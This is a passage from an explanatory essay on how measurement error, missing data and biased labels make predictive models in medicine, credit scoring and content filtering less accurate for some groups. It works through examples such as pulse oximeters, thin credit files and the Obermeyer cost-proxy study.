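Var stands for variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The slope of a fitted line is the covariance of the reading and the outcome, divided by the variance of the reading. Random error leaves the covariance at β × Var(true) but increases the variance of the readings, so the slope shrinks. Many of the highest readings are high partly because of random error, and those patients' true blood pressure and risk are closer to the average.

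Suppose true blood pressure has a standard deviation of 15 units, or a variance of 225. If careful nurses using the right cuff make errors with a standard deviation of 5, or a variance of 25, the estimated slope is 225/250, or 90%, of its true size. It falls to 50% if hurried nurses using the wrong cuff make errors with a standard deviation of 15.

If every patient's readings were equally poor, the flatter slope would give the best straight-line predictions available from them, and poor measurement would only add noise. But when one group is measured well and another badly, a single slope can't be the best for both. If the careful nurses see 90% of patients, the hurried nurses see the other 10%, and both groups of patients have the same distribution of true pressures, the shared slope is 225/270 (83%) of β. That is slightly too flat for the first group and much too steep for the second.

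Suppose the average risk is 10% and β is 0.2 percentage points per unit. A badly measured patient whose reading is 30 units below average typically has a true pressure only 15 units below average and a risk of 7%, but the shared model predicts 5%. For a reading 30 units above average, the true risk is 13% and the model predicts 15%. These errors cancel across the group, so its average prediction is right, and a hospital that checked only the average would find nothing wrong. Patients with low readings are harmed most, because the model underestimates their risk.

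The formula is exact only for a straight-line model with a single feature. With several features, the coefficient of a well-measured feature related to blood pressure, such as age, can include part of the effect of blood pressure.

### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

Other errors consistently go in one direction for one group. A pulse oximeter, a small device usually clipped to a finger, estimates how much oxygen the blood carries by shining light through the skin. Testing blood drawn from an artery is more accurate. Draft guidance from the FDA, the American medical device regulator, reports that laboratory studies suggest some oximeters differ in accuracy between people with light and dark skin, especially when oxygen is low (*Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, 2025). In 2022 an expert panel advising the FDA concluded that these differences put patients with dark skin at greater risk.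 It added that other factors, such as poor blood flow, explain part of the differences.

If an oximeter reads three percentage points too high for a patient whose true oxygen level is 90%, the record will show 93%, and a hospital that gives oxygen at 92% or below will not give it. Repeating the measurement would not help, because every reading would be too high. A model trained mostly on light-skinned patients will also have learned that a reading of 93% is fairly safe.

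Oximeters are least reliable when a patient's oxygen is low, which is when the reading matters most. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* compared 11,018 pairs of readings from 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units. Each pair had one reading from arterial blood and one from one of five oximeter models that the health service had given to people with COVID at home. All five models overestimated oxygen when the true level was low.

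In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) used a less direct test, asking whether a model could predict patients' race from their vital signs. They matched 844 Black and 844 White patients in American intensive care units by age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. With heart rate, breathing rate and oximeter readings, the model had an AUC of 0.72. When arterial measurements replaced the oximeter readings, the AUC fell to 0.60. Typical arterial values were almost the same in both groups, 97.6% for Black patients and 97.4% for White patients, while typical oximeter values were 99% and 98%. The oximeter readings therefore contain information about race that is mostly absent from the blood itself. Even without a group label, a model could in principle use this information to learn a correction for the device's error, but it could also learn from it how hospitals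 treat the two groups differently.

Errors in oximeter readings can also affect diagnoses. Sleep clinics often judge the severity of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during the night, partly by drops in the oximeter reading. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports a study from the hospital group Mass General Brigham that compared oxygen-based scoring with airflow measurements. The oxygen-based scoring picked up roughly 20% fewer of the breathing events seen in airflow for Black participants than for White participants. Unless oxygen really fell less during those events, Black patients' records will understate how severe their apnoea is.

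The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance recommends that manufacturers test new oximeters on at least 150 healthy people, with at least a quarter of them in each of three bands of skin tone, and show that the device works equally well across skin tones. The recommendations are not binding, and the FDA has not finalized them. According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, the agency listed the final version in October 2026 as a second-tier priority for the coming fiscal year. Even a strict standard for new devices would leave the old readings in the records that hospitals use to train their models.

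### A family history that nobody recorded

Missing information is sometimes recorded as "no" instead of "unknown". This often happens with a patient's family history of cancer. The doctor may not have asked, or the patient may not know what a grandparent or an estranged father died of.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 10% have a family history of a certain cancer. Those with a family history have an 8% risk of developing it, and everyone else has a 4% risk. Half of the family histories are missing from their records.

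| | People | Real risk | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| History recorded | 50 | 8% | 4 |
| History unrecorded | 50 | 8% | 4 |
| No history | 900 | 4% | 36 |

The model's data does not distinguish the second row from the third. It shows 950 people without a history, of whom 40 develop cancer, so the model gives all 950 a risk of 40/950, or 4.2%. That is slightly too high for 900 of them and about half the real risk for the other 50. The model is still calibrated, since 4.2% of the people with that score do get cancer.

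Now suppose that this group makes up a tenth of the training data, and that the other nine tenths have the same risks but complete histories. In the larger group, people with no history have a 4.0% risk. A model without group labels will predict almost exactly 4.0% for everyone without a recorded history, which underestimates the smaller group's risk. Adding the group label as a feature raises the estimate for the smaller group to 4.2%. This corrects the group's average, but the model still predicts only about half the real risk for the 50 people with a hidden history.

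### Colorectal cancer risk with and without race

In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) tested this remedy on real data. They used a study of 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, 69% Black and 31% White, recruited between 2002 and 2009, mainly at community health centres in twelve southeastern states. Participants reported whether a parent or full sibling had had colorectal cancer. Within ten years, 1.5% of Black participants and 1.3% of White participants developed the disease, according to surveys, cancer registries and death records.

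Colorectal cancer was more common among Black participants than White participants, but fewer Black participants reported a family history of it (5.9% compared with 8.4%) and more did not know their family history (7.2% compared with 4.4%). After adjustment for age, the odds ratio for cancer in those with a reported history, compared with those without, was 1.74 for White participants and 0.98 for Black participants, so reported history helped predict cancer only among White participants.

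The researchers then fitted two models to the same features, including age, sex, earlier screening, smoking and exercise. The race-blind model had a single odds ratio for family history, 1.26. The race-adjusted model had a separate one for each group, 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants. It also gave Black participants without a reported history 1.38 times the odds of otherwise similar White participants.

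The adjusted model fitted the data significantly better than the race-blind model, which had underestimated the risk of Black participants and overestimated that of White participants. The adjusted model was better calibrated for both groups. Both models ranked people poorly, and the adjustment barely changed this. The AUC rose from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants and from 0.612 to 0.613 for White participants.

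Adding race made a larger difference to who would be flagged. If clinics offered screening to the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, Black participants would make up 66.1% of those chosen by the race-blind model and 74.4% of those chosen by the adjusted model. The share of Black participants offered screening would rise from about 48% to 54%, and the share of White participants offered it would fall from about 55% to 41%.

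Missing family histories probably explain only part of this. Suppose Black participants had reported only half of their family histories, all of them correctly. About 6% of the people without a reported history would then have one, which would lower an odds ratio of 1.74 only to about 1.66. For the ratio to fall to 0.98, many of the reported histories would also have to be wrong, perhaps because people named the wrong cancer, or family history would have to matter less for some other reason. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of misreporting may contribute. Their results held when they treated "don't know" as a separate answer, and when they added income, education and insurance to the model.

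The figure of 1.38 probably accounts for most of the change in who gets flagged, since 94% of Black participants reported no family history. The researchers attribute the higher odds to several causes, including unequal screening, access to care and environment. The study is therefore good evidence that a model that leaves out race can underestimate a group's risk, but weaker evidence that badly recorded family history is the main reason.

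### The dispute over race as an input

Medicine, however, has mostly been moving toward removing race from clinical tools. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* sets out the case for doing so. Race is a social and political classification that corresponds poorly to genetic ancestry, and building it into medicine may reinforce the false belief that racial groups are biologically distinct. Some of the tools also produced strange results. AAFP's *Reassessing race-based clinical prediction tools* describes one set of heart risk equations that rated a 40-year-old Black man who had never smoked as a higher risk than a White smoker of the same age.

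The best-known case is kidney function, which doctors estimate from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Older equations gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same creatinine level, which made their disease look milder. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) describes how this delayed their access to transplants. A new equation dropped race in 2021, and the 2024 international kidney guidelines, quoted in Pharmacy Times (2026), reject race as an input.

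Including race had opposite effects in the two cases. In the kidney equations it made Black patients look healthier, so they received less care, while in the colorectal model it made them look more at risk, so they would receive more screening. CMSS (2023), the American council of medical specialty societies, concluded that including race can be beneficial, neutral or harmful, and that the best choice will probably differ between tools. Zink and colleagues agree that their result may not apply to other tools. Adding race may not help if the model then fits chance patterns in the training data, or if the labels are biased against the group.

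By November 2026, a growing number of specialties and institutions had given up race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). The change is incomplete even in kidney care. McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) reports that health systems have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly, and in June the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations were still urging clinicians to use race-free estimates in decisions about medicines. According to the brief by CHCF, a Californian health foundation, old tools persist partly because clinicians, software vendors, specialty societies and payers share responsibility for them, which makes change hard to coordinate.

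Better measurement can make the choice less pressing. Pharmacy Times notes that equations that add cystatin C, a second substance in the blood, are promising where doctors need a more precise estimate of kidney function. For colorectal cancer, clinics could ask every patient about their relatives, help those who don't know to find out, and stop recording "don't know" as "no". Unlike a race adjustment, these steps could identify the 50 people in the example whose family history is missing.

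## Thin credit files

When a hospital's model is less accurate for a minority group, the cause may be the model or the records, and it is hard to tell which. Researchers have separated these two causes most carefully in American credit scoring. American lenders report most consumer loans to the same three credit bureaus, so economists can follow millions of borrowers for years, including people whom a lender turned down.

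### From credit file to credit score

The three companies, known as credit bureaus, keep a file on each borrower. It lists credit cards, car loans, student loans, mortgages and other debts, with the balance and any late payments on each. It also shows debts that went to collectors and the inquiries lenders made when the person applied for credit. It does not directly show income, savings or spending.

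To build a score, a company takes credit files from a past date, checks who fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next two years, and fits a model that predicts this from the files. It then converts the model's estimate for each new applicant into a number, usually between 300 and 850. The scale is usually set so that a fixed increase in points multiplies the odds of repayment by the same factor at any score. According to *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024), scoring companies attribute about 35% of the variation in scores to payment history, 30% to amounts owed, 15% to the length of the history, and 10% each to new credit and the mix of account types. The law bars them from using race, sex, salary or occupation.

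A thin file, one with few accounts or a short history, lowers the score directly through the length of the history. It also gives the model little evidence to set against a lapse. Suppose one borrower in five is unreliable and misses 10% of payments, while the rest miss 1%. The odds that a borrower is unreliable start at 1 to 4, or 0.25. A missed payment multiplies these odds by 10, and each payment made on time multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or 10/11. For two borrowers who have each missed one payment, the odds are:

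12 payments due: 0.25 × 10 × (10/11)^11 = 0.88, a 47% chance of being unreliable

60 payments due: 0.25 × 10 × (10/11)^59 = 0.009, a 1% chance

Without the lapse, the chances would have been 7% and less than 0.1%. Years of other payments outweigh an old lapse in the longer file, but the lapse dominates the short one. The resulting 47% is nearly useless to a lender, because about half the people with such a file are reliable and nothing in it distinguishes them from the rest. Thin files can therefore make scores less accurate as well as lower. Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit*, which Giving Compass reposted, notes that a single late payment from many years ago can do outsized damage to a thin file.

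### How many people have no usable file

In December 2020, 7.0 million American adults had no credit record. Kambara counts another 9.8% of adults, about 25 million people, whose records were too sparse or too old for a common scoring model. Together, the two groups made up 12.5% of adults, down from 18.4% in 2010. These are still the current official figures, and the Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) uses them. Many more people have a score based on very little data. The credit bureau Equifax estimated in 2022 that 62 million people had no more than two accounts on file, though some of them had no score.

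The breakdown by race is out of date. According to the trade publication National Mortgage Professional, the CFPB originally estimated that about 15% of Black and Hispanic consumers had no credit record in 2010, compared with 9% of White consumers. Another 13% of Black, 12% of Hispanic and 7% of White consumers had a record that the model could not score. The sample behind those figures left out files that held only closed accounts, collections or deferred student loans. Correcting this and a smaller mistake cut the estimated share of all adults without a record in 2010 from 11.0% to 5.8%. The CFPB's 2025 update did not recalculate the shares by race.

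### How accurate the scores are

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied people who do have a credit score. They obtained anonymised files on about 50 million consumers from the credit bureau TransUnion, covering 2009 to 2017, and linked them to property deeds, information on mortgage lenders, and a marketing database of names and addresses. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants.

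Refused applicants have no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether applicants, approved or refused, fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after applying. Among approved borrowers, 42% of those who fell behind on these other debts also fell behind on their mortgage, compared with 4% of the rest. But this measure identified only 35% of the approved borrowers who fell behind on their mortgage. A second method, which used the relationship between the two outcomes to estimate mortgage defaults among refused applicants, led to similar conclusions. The comparison excluded the roughly 9% of refused applicants who had no other credit account, so the study provides little evidence about people with the thinnest files.

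The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants (0.805) than for other applicants (0.863). It was 9% lower for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes (0.787) than for everyone else (0.868).

Minority status and income are both estimates. The researchers inferred minority status from names and neighbourhoods, and in a check against self-reported race the method identified only 57% of minority home buyers. These errors mix the two groups, so the true gap between them is probably larger than the measured one. The gap between income groups may be overstated, because TransUnion estimates income partly from the debts and card payments in a person's file, and some people may have been placed in the low-income group because their files were thin.

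### Testing the model and the files separately

The scoring model could cause the gap in two ways. File entries might have a different meaning for minority borrowers, which a single model would not capture, or the majority's records might dominate the fitting. Blattner and Nelson tested both possibilities by building their own models from the files of 364,979 applicants, 23% of them from minorities. They fitted a separate model for each group, then a shared model that weighted the two groups equally. The table gives results for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, using 219 features.

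| | AUC, minority | Gap to others | AUC, low income | Gap to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore | 0.774 | 0.055 | 0.744 | 0.086 |
| One model for everyone | 0.840 | 0.047 | 0.814 | 0.077 |
| A separate model for each group | 0.839 | 0.048 | 0.814 | 0.074 |
| Equal weight for each group | 0.840 | 0.046 | 0.812 | 0.076 |

The new models were more accurate for everyone, and more accurate for minority applicants than VantageScore was for other applicants (0.829). But neither remedy narrowed the gap much. The data included more than 80,000 minority applicants, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain this. XGBoost might have already distinguished the groups using other features, which would have made separate models redundant. A simple model with 35 features was probably less able to do that, yet separate versions of it barely narrowed the gap either. Blattner and Nelson conclude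 that a given entry in a credit file predicts much the same thing in every group.

VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. It was 0.82 for people with no past default and 0.72 for those who had once been 90 days late. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious default on file.

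To measure how much this mattered, the researchers sorted applicants into nine categories by the thickness of the file, whether it included a mortgage, and how serious any past default was. They counted a file as thin if it had fewer than nine accounts over the person's lifetime or less than ten years of history. They assigned each category its average AUC across all applicants, then calculated what each group's overall AUC would be if the groups differed only in their mix of files. This calculation reproduced 46% of the gap for minority applicants and 53% of the gap for low-income applicants. The figures are approximate because an AUC for a whole population also depends on comparisons between people in different categories, which an average over categories leaves out.

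Thin files with a serious default made up 24% of minority applicants' files and 11% of other applicants'. Such files contain little other information to weigh against a few bad entries. Thin files without any default were about equally common in both groups, at 14% and 15%, so thinness alone was not the main difference between the groups.

### The rest of the gap

The other half of the gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted. Among applicants with thin, clean files, the AUC was 0.752 for minority applicants and 0.827 for others. Among applicants whose files showed a serious default, the two groups' AUCs were within about two points of each other. The unexplained difficulty is therefore in predicting a first default.

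One possible reason is that the bureau has less complete records of defaults by minority and low-income borrowers, who may use payday lenders and others that do not report to it. Blattner and Nelson added payday loan records from a specialist bureau to their models, but the gap stayed the same. Other kinds of unreported default could still contribute to the gap.

They also suggest that a first default may be harder to predict in these groups whatever the file contains. Earlier research found that minority and low-income workers' earnings are more exposed to recessions, and a household with little cash to spare can fall behind after one bad month. In the credit files, people with clean records were more likely to move into default if they were from a minority (5%) than if they were not (3%), but this evidence is only suggestive. If this explanation is right, the remaining gap is noise in Chen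 and colleagues' sense. Adding more loan accounts to the file would do little to reduce it, though information about income and savings might help.

### What inaccurate scores cost applicants

In Blattner and Nelson's model of mortgage lending, a lender cannot observe an applicant's true risk but has two measures of it, each with a random error. One is the credit score, and the other combines everything else the lender knows, such as the applicant's income and the size of the deposit. The lender averages the two measures with the typical risk in the applicant's group, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable, and approves anyone whose estimated risk is below a cutoff.

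Suppose a lender knows only an applicant's score and the average for the applicant's group. The cutoff for a loan is 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, the group average is 50, and the applicant's score indicates 70. If the score is reliable enough to warrant 80% of the weight, with the rest going to the group average, the lender's estimate is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66 and the applicant gets the loan. If the score warrants only 40%, the estimate is 58 and the lender refuses the same applicant.

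To estimate the size of the errors, the researchers needed to know how risky the applicants near the cutoff were. American banks lend a little more freely in the year before regulators examine their record in lower-income areas, and the extra borrowers are people who would otherwise have narrowly been refused. If lenders had no useful information, these borrowers would default about as often as the average borrower. The larger the gap between the two default rates, the better the lenders' information must be. The researchers then used how closely defaults followed scores to estimate how much of that information came from the score.

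The standard deviation of the score's error was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others, and about 1.2 times as large for low-income applicants as for people with higher incomes. Blattner and Nelson then recalculated lending decisions as if scores were equally precise for minority and other applicants. The minority approval rate rose from 37.4% to 45.4%, compared with 54.5% for everyone else, which cut the gap from 17.1 percentage points to 9.1. Among approved minority applicants, the share whom a fully informed lender would have refused fell from 14% to 5%.

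The reduction of about half that the paper's summary gives for "disadvantaged groups" applies only to minorities. The approval rate for low-income applicants rose from 35.7% to 36.5%, so almost the entire gap remained. More precise scores mainly helped lenders avoid bad loans to this group.

These results assume that true risk and the errors both follow bell curves, and that the errors in the two clues are unrelated. They also assume that lenders compete until they make no profit, lose 40% of the loan when a borrower defaults, and know how noisy the score is for each group, though the law forbids them to score people by race. The calculation leaves out interest rates, so a lender can only accept or refuse an applicant. It also holds applicants' true risk fixed, so the remaining 9 points reflect other differences between the groups. The estimates come from refinancing loans in lower-income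 areas, and the one for low-income applicants near the cutoff is very imprecise. The calculation does not identify any data that would make the scores equally precise.

The effect could also be larger than the model suggests, because the model covers only one round of decisions. A refused applicant has no new account on which to build a payment history, so the file is still thin at the next application. Albanesi and Vamossy's figures fit this pattern. After adjustment for age and place, 38% of people with subprime scores had a credit card, compared with 80% of those with prime scores, although the subprime group applied more often. Blattner and Nelson raise the possibility that refusals keep files thin, but they do not measure how much one refusal affects later scores.

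### Can a better model make up for a thin file?

Albanesi and Vamossy dispute the conclusion that the files are the main obstacle. They used 79 features from Experian files from 2004 to 2015 to train a model that combines a neural network with decision trees, and compared it with a conventional credit score. The new model raised the AUC from 0.802 to 0.881 for minority consumers and from 0.864 to 0.910 for others, narrowing the gap from 0.062 to 0.029. The conventional score was much less accurate for thin files than for thick ones, but the new model was almost equally accurate for both. Giving minority consumers the same mix of thin and thick files as everyone else would have raised the conventional score's AUC by 0.019 and the new model's by only 0.004.

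In both studies, a better model improved predictions for minority borrowers but left a gap. The studies differ on how much of the gap closed, possibly because they tested different people. Albanesi and Vamossy included everyone with a credit file, and counted people as minority if they lived in a postcode where most residents were Black or Hispanic. Blattner and Nelson included only mortgage applicants and classified them individually. When Albanesi and Vamossy matched their data to mortgage records that state each borrower's race, their model ranked Black and Hispanic borrowers about one percentile lower, relative to other borrowers, than the conventional score did. Thin files thus seem to limit accuracy less than the 2021 study implied, at least outside the mortgage market, although no model can score someone who has no file.

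### False entries

A credit file may also contain mistakes. According to PYMNTS's *Credit Reporting Breakdowns Drive CFPB Complaint Wave*, complaints to the CFPB have roughly doubled each year since 2023, and they repeatedly involve inaccurate data and confused identities. Complaint counts don't reliably measure how common errors are, because people who never check their files don't complain and some complaints are unfounded. The counts also can't be used to determine whether minority consumers' files contain more errors.

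Even if errors were equally common in every group, they would do more harm to groups with more thin files. In the earlier example, one falsely recorded missed payment would raise the chance that a borrower is unreliable from 7% to 47% in the short file, and from less than 0.1% to 1% in the long one. Some errors also make files thin. Bureaus, like hospitals, sometimes fail to match all of a person's records, and Kambara describes the resulting "fragment files".

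### Adding bank and rent records

Bank records contain much of what credit files lack, including income, savings and regular bills. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025) tests whether this information improves predictions. The study combined credit files and bank records for people who opened a credit account between April 2018 and March 2019, and used them to predict default within a year. FinRegLab, a non-profit, published the research with funding from JPMorgan Chase and Capital One.

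| | Credit file only | Credit file and bank records |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional model (AUC) | 0.865 | 0.868 |
| Machine learning model (AUC) | 0.883 | 0.885 |

Changing the model improved the AUC about six times as much as adding bank records did. For a lender with a strict risk limit, the baseline approval rate was 65.2%. Bank records alone raised it by 0.5 percentage points, a better model by 2.5, and both together by 3.0. Accuracy improved for every racial and income group the researchers examined.

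The study could not properly test how much bank records help the people who should benefit most. Everyone in it already had a loan and a bank account linked to a data service, and the researchers excluded the few people without a credit score. Only 13% had incomes of $51,000 or less. Zhao and Cochran expect larger gains for people with little credit history but acknowledge that their data cannot confirm this. Some support comes from a related study of more than 38,000 small-business loans, in which bank records were particularly useful for judging young firms and owners short of money (FinRegLab, 2025).

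A drawback of using bank records is that they reveal a lot about a person's private life. The data service that supplied Zhao and Cochran sorts transactions into 64 categories, and the transaction descriptions can show which clinic, church or bar a person pays. Borrowers have to agree to share this data, but someone with no other way to get a loan may feel unable to refuse.

Rent and utility bills are a narrower alternative, since they show whether a person pays regularly without exposing everything else. Their effect would depend on whether landlords and utilities report all payments or only missed ones. If people miss rent as often as they miss loan payments, adding 24 on-time rent payments to the short file with one lapse would reduce the chance that the borrower is unreliable from 47% to 8%. But if a landlord reports only missed rent, one missed month would raise that chance from 7% to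 44% for a tenant with 12 clean loan payments, however many months of rent they had paid before.

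## Outcomes recorded wrongly

Missing or inaccurate features make an outcome harder to predict, while inaccurate labels train the model to predict the wrong outcome. The harm from label errors depends mainly on whether they are spread evenly or skew one group's labels in a consistent direction.

### Errors spread evenly

Suppose tired clerks enter one outcome in ten wrongly, at random, in both directions and equally often for every group. Among patients whose true risk of infection is r, the share recorded as infected is

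0.9 × r + 0.1 × (1 − r) = 0.1 + 0.8r

A true risk of 0.9 looks like 0.82, and a true risk of 0.05 looks like 0.14, so the scores are wrong at both ends of the scale, though equally wrong for every group. The order of the patients stays the same, and a true risk of 0.5 still looks like 0.5, so a model that flags everyone above 0.5 will flag the same people as before. But the difference between high-risk and low-risk patients shrinks by a fifth, so the model needs more records to detect it, which affects groups with few records most.

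### Errors in one direction for one group

Now suppose the clerks make no mistakes, but doctors overlook a fifth of the infections in one group. Of 1,000 patients in that group with a true risk of 0.6, 600 have an infection and the doctors record 480. The model learns that such patients have a risk of 0.48. In general, if doctors record a fraction f of a group's true cases as non-cases, a member with true risk r appears to have risk

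(1 − f) × r

A model that flags at 0.5 will flag members of the group only if (1 − f)r is above 0.5, so r must be above 0.5/(1 − f).

| Share of true cases recorded as non-cases (f) | Apparent risk when the true risk is 0.6 | True risk above which the model flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.556 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.625 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.714 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.000 |

When doctors miss half the group's infections, the model flags a patient in that group only if the patient is certain to be infected. More records of the same kind would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of (1 − f)r. The AUC within the group would not reveal the problem, because the model still ranks its patients in the right order.

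The formula assumes that doctors miss the same fraction of infections at every level of risk. If they mostly miss patients with unusual symptoms, the error will be concentrated on those patients. Non-cases can also be wrongly recorded as cases. If this happens to a fraction g of a group's non-cases, a true risk of r appears in the data as r + g(1 − r), and the model flags members of the group once their true risk reaches (0.5 − g)/(1 − g), which is 0.375 when g is 0.2.

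### Features that reveal the group

The model can apply a lower estimate to one group only if its features indicate who belongs to that group. Suppose the features contain no information about group membership, and patients with the same features have the same true risk in both groups. If the affected group makes up a share p of these patients, their apparent risk is (1 − pf)r. With p at 0.1 and f at 0.2, this is 0.98r. The doctors' mistakes then lower every patient's estimated risk, in both groups, by only 2%, and the model flags everyone whose true risk is above 0.51.

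If the hospital adds the patient's preferred language as a feature, and 90% of the people who speak a certain language belong to the affected group, the apparent risk for those speakers is 0.82r. The model then flags them only when r is above 0.61, which is almost the same threshold as if it had the group label. In the colorectal cancer study by Zink and colleagues, information about race improved predictions because it helped make up for faults in other features, but when the labels are wrong, the same information lets the model learn the error more exactly.

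In many datasets, people's group can be predicted very accurately from the other features. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. The AUC was 0.998 for sex in chest X-rays and 0.93 for sex in census data, but 0.69 for race in the records of American defendants. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled true cases in the disadvantaged group, the resulting gaps between groups were largest in the datasets where group was easiest to predict.

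### Spending as a stand-in for illness

A label can also record the wrong thing. Developers often use a stand-in label, an outcome that is easy to record, in place of the one that matters. The best-known example comes from American programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are scarce, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. They applied such tools to about 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates from 2019.

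*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used tool at a large academic hospital, using the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The tool used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict the cost of their care the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

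Among patients at the threshold for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

However, the score predicted spending accurately for both groups. Black patients in the top 5% of scores went on to have costs of $35,541 a year, and White patients $34,059. The fault was using spending to represent illness. Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower than those of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination and mistrust between patients and doctors. Black patients had lower costs for surgery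 and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests late treatment more than good health.

The researchers then trained three new models on the same features, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients among them | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
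| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients who would qualify. The new model identified more of the sick patients, but fewer of those whose care had high costs.

The paper's summary and many accounts of it report a larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients at the threshold were equally ill in both groups. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, information no model would have in advance, so it measures the size of the disparity better than it measures what a new label could achieve. The count of chronic conditions is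 also imperfect because it depends on diagnoses. People who see doctors less often receive fewer diagnoses, so the true difference in illness may be larger than the measured one.

### What happened to the tool

Susan Morse's article *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* identifies the manufacturer as Optum, which called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use much more than predicted cost to choose patients. Doctors at the hospital did have other information, but it changed the share of Black patients enrolled only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with the same scores had been chosen at random.

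The manufacturer also repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the features and the fitting method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

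This success did not spread to the whole industry. Obermeyer (2024) told the U.S. Senate in written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". He added that many developers still described their cost predictors as predicting "health risks" or "health needs", and urged public insurers to require an honest description of what a tool predicts before paying for it.

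### When no better label exists

Some true outcomes cannot be recorded. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but can only find out whether the police arrest that person. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* shows that developers who have only a substitute for the true outcome can sometimes improve predictions by removing features.

If two defendants have the same number of past arrests but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that one has probably committed fewer crimes and, other things being equal, will probably commit fewer in future, by the reasoning that Zilka and colleagues applied to arrests in Texas. But the police are more likely to arrest that defendant again. A model that predicts arrests and includes the neighbourhood as a feature will therefore give the less dangerous defendant a higher score. For models that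 are linear in the added feature, the paper proves that a feature makes predictions of the true outcome worse if, among people who are alike on the other features, the feature is correlated with the stand-in label and the true outcome in opposite directions. Extra features do no such harm if the stand-in differs from the truth only by independent random error.

Nobody can check a feature's correlation with an outcome that nobody observes. A developer therefore has to assume how much neighbourhood affects crime, and the right decision about using neighbourhood as a feature depends on that assumption.

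Medicine allows a better test because illness is easier to observe. The researchers used artificial data resembling the hospital records from the Obermeyer study and trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 features, including past spending and demographics, and the other used 128, all describing current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and more of the patients it selected were Black. Past spending had helped the larger model predict future spending, including the part unrelated to illness.

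### Labels that people assign by judgement

Some labels record annotators' opinions. Companies that filter abusive posts, for example, have often trained their software on posts that paid annotators marked as offensive or harmless. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that annotators marked tweets in African American English as offensive more often than other tweets. Models trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to flag tweets by African Americans as tweets by others. Offensiveness is a matter of judgment, so the difference in ratings alone does not prove that the annotators made mistakes. But in an experiment, annotators who were told that a tweet was probably in this dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Some of the original labels were therefore wrong because annotators had misread ordinary speech.

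In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and other colleagues later found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. These errors are unlikely to be diluted, because the words the model reads also reveal the dialect. If annotators mark a fifth of a dialect's harmless posts as offensive, then by the formula above, a filter set at 0.5 will remove posts in that dialect once their true chance of being abusive reaches 0.375.

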